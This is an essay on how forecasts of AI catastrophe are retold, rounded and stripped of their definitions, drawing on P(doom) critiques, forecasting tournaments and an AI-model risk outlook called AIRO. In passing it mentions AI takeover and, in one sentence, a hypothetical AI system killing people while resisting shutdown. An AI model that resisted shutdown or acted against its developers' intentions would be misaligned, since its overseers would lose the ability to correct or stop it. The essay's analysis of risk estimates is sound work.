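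The scale is usually the first thing lost when an estimate is retold. A newspaper that quotes a climate report doesn't reprint the table defining its probability terms, and an editor can easily cut numbers in brackets to shorten a sentence.

A headline may drop the number even when the speaker gives both a word and a number. In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience that there was "a very real possibility — maybe 20 percent" that within a year, AI misalignment would stop them from going about life normally. He said they might be dead or enslaved, or suffer from the collateral damage. The news site Futurism quoted him in full, but under the headline *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026). The headline kept the deadline but replaced the 20% with "could" and left out the mildest of the three outcomes.

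Wilkins also opens the article by saying that the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be a coin toss. Christiano mentioned a coin flip only for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and he gave no deadline in that quotation. The article therefore combines the number from one of his estimates with the deadline from another.

### The case against numbers for AI catastrophe

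Even a perfect format can convey only what the forecaster knew, and critics of AI catastrophe estimates think forecasters know very little. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such estimates "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past events, deriving it from a well-tested theory, or relying on personal judgment. Astronomers can do the first two for asteroids, because they can count craters and calculate orbits. Nobody can do either for human extinction from AI, so forecasters have only their judgment to rely on, and nobody has a record of correct judgments about extinction.

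The two accept that proof of such a risk may come too late. But they argue that governments have to choose among dangers, and don't spend much effort on alien invasions. They want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) adds that people make many predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, rather than to describe the future. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. A mainframe maker once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

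Some people who give estimates agree with part of this. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective judgment may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers don't have to ask for it as a probability, and recommends other ways to quantify uncertainty.

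The critics' best experimental support is the study by Karger and colleagues, in which presenting the question differently lowered college graduates' estimates by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers might react less strongly, but a belief that depends so heavily on the form of the question is hardly a belief about AI.

However, most of these objections apply equally to words. Someone who says that AI "probably won't" kill everyone is also making a judgment without past cases or a tested theory. Replacing "10%" with "a real danger" doesn't improve the evidence, and it makes the claim harder for readers to identify. People seeking attention don't need numbers either, since Coxon's warning got over 100 million views without one.

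The lack of evidence also counts against confident claims that the risk is tiny. If nobody can justify a figure of 10%, nobody can justify one of 0.001% either, and a government that treats the risk as negligible is relying on the second figure, whether or not it says so.

Of the complaints about numbers, only borrowed authority applies to them more than to words. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, the figure rests on thousands of earlier forecasts that somebody could check. "A 10% chance of extinction" is written the same way but has no such record behind it. People rated hurricane tweets with numbers as slightly more reliable than those with words, though nobody seems to have tested this with forecasts of catastrophe. A writer can reduce the problem by saying what the number is based on, as in "his personal guess is 10%".

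### The case for numbers

Replacing numbers with words can hide disagreements. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 would both be "highly unlikely" on NATO's scale, so a reader who saw only that phrase couldn't tell that the AI experts thought the risk was about eight times as high.

They also allow people to weigh costs against benefits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the calculation is

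0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This sum is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is 820,000. The wording "slightly reduce the risk" would have hidden that ambiguity. But the sum also illustrates the critics' point, because the 0.1% is an assumption, and mathematicians' effect on the risk is probably even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

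A third argument for numbers is that people can score them. A forecaster who says that a currency crisis "may" come soon can never be wrong, while one who gives it a 70% chance by December can build up a track record. This argument is strong for events like currency crises but weak for human extinction because, as Harford notes, setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to check such a forecast.

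Even humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk was better. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and another gives it practically none. The first person gives survival a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it nearly 1, so survival would favor the second by a ratio of only about 1.1. Someone who had considered them equally credible should still consider them almost equally credible.

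### Does the forecasting evidence carry over?

Friedman and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence that precise numbers contain useful information. They rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to a few values, as a standard scale does. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with the scale recommended to American analysts.

The cost of rounding depends on how far it moves a forecast. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability *p* and somebody forecasts *f*, the average error is

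p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can avoid only the second part. Rounding a correct forecast of 15% to 25%, the middle of NATO's "unlikely" range, adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the average error, making it about 8% larger.

This shows that putting good forecasters' estimates about elections and wars into words loses information, but it doesn't show that anyone has such information about AI catastrophe. The tournament's questions were about familiar kinds of events, most were answered within a year or so, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. None of this is true of extinction. If somebody's 10% had no connection to the real risk, rounding it to "unlikely" would lose nothing of value.

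Forecasting records are also least informative about very small probabilities. Rounding a correct 0.5% to 5% adds only about 0.002 to the average error, a fifth as much as in the previous example, although the new forecast is ten times too high. It takes many questions to notice such a mistake. Among 20 unrelated events, the chance that none will happen is 36% if each has a 5% chance and 90% if each has a 0.5% chance, so seeing none happen would not show which forecast was right.

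The tournament evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a reteller should pass on the forecaster's number and let the reader decide how much to trust it, because nobody knows in advance whether an estimate contains information.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

One way to avoid the scoring problem is to forecast less extreme harms that people can observe. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses AI models to make such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it on September 11. Each week, four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) estimate the chance of various disasters, and the institute publishes the median. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and submits a short explanation with its probabilities.

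AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table shows its first forecasts of a catastrophe whose immediate cause is AI. The human experts belong to a panel that the institute asked a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Deadline | AIRO's four models (median) | Human experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
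| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models also forecast cumulative harm from cyberattacks, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and epidemics started by people. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A headline about "a chance of 100,000 deaths" would be wrong, because an attack that caused $220 billion in damage without killing anybody would also count.

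The institute's main argument for trusting the models is that one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is impressive, but a benchmark can score only questions that already have answers, so it has the same limitation as the political tournament. The four models are also less independent than four strangers would be, because two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all can find published human estimates online. If they rely on the same sources, their agreement adds little evidence.

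*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, makes the strongest objection to using smaller harms as a guide to larger ones. People have extrapolated from ordinary terrorist attacks to much deadlier ones, but AI has caused too few deaths to show a reliable trend. Even a reliable trend would describe today's AI, while most of the worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

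The expert panel's own answers show how weak the connection may be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would obviously pass that threshold as well. The chance of a catastrophe, given that some event passes it, is therefore roughly

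2% ÷ 62% ≈ 3.2%

If an expert with those beliefs learned only that a smaller disaster was certain to happen, their estimate for a catastrophe should rise from 2% to just 3.2%. This is an approximation, because the two medians may come from different people. Details of the disaster could change the estimate much more. An AI system that killed 60 people while resisting shutdown would be more worrying than a software error that crashed a train.

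Forecasts of smaller harms are more useful for identifying which forecasters to listen to. The panel expected the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figure will be an early check on both. A forecaster who does well on many such questions deserves more attention on AI in general, though being right about fraud in 2026 is only limited evidence that they will be right about extinction in 2050.

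AIRO can also record changes of opinion. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and a jump in their answers is informative even when the level is wrong. A rise from 0.5% to 3% in a weekly series would be a reason to ask what had happened, but it would not show on NATO's scale, where both figures are "highly unlikely".

### Numbers still need their definitions

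A precise figure doesn't keep the rest of a forecast, such as the definition of the event, from drifting. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two surveys asked different experts, but much of the gap presumably comes from different definitions of catastrophe.

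The conditions attached to an estimate matter almost as much. The panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progress through 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the estimate was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, more than twelve times as high.

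Professional forecasters make these mistakes too. In the post that launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute kept Amodei's 25% but changed the event and added a time limit. The post opens by presenting the figure as his estimate for extinction in the coming decades. In the Axios article it links to, he was talking about things going "really, really badly", with no deadline.

AIRO's own forecast has already changed in retelling. Harford calls the project the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook" and gives its estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, while the launch post gives 6%. He may have used a different week's results, and a date next to the figure would have shown whether he did.

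### A forecast rewritten

AIRO's estimate for 2050 is a good example because the institute published every part of it. The right-hand column shows how each part could go wrong.

| Part | What the institute published | A careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI is the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population | AI wipes out humanity |
| Time limit | By the end of 2050 | "Soon" |
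| Condition | None | If AI keeps improving rapidly |
| Speaker | Four AI models, on September 10, 2026 | "Experts" |
| Number | 6%, the median | "Could" |
| Range | 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Left out |

A news report could include all six parts in two sentences:

> Forecasts from four AI models gave a 6% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's people by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts on September 10, 2026. The models' estimates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5% and did not assume any particular pace of AI progress.

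The 6% is the median, so a careful writer might add "median" for readers who know the term. The range shows only how far the four models disagreed, so the true risk could easily lie outside it, particularly if they all made the same mistake.

A headline can't fit all of this, but it can keep the four parts that readers would find hardest to guess, as in "AI models see 6% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050". That is 14 words, as many as in Futurism's headline about Christiano.
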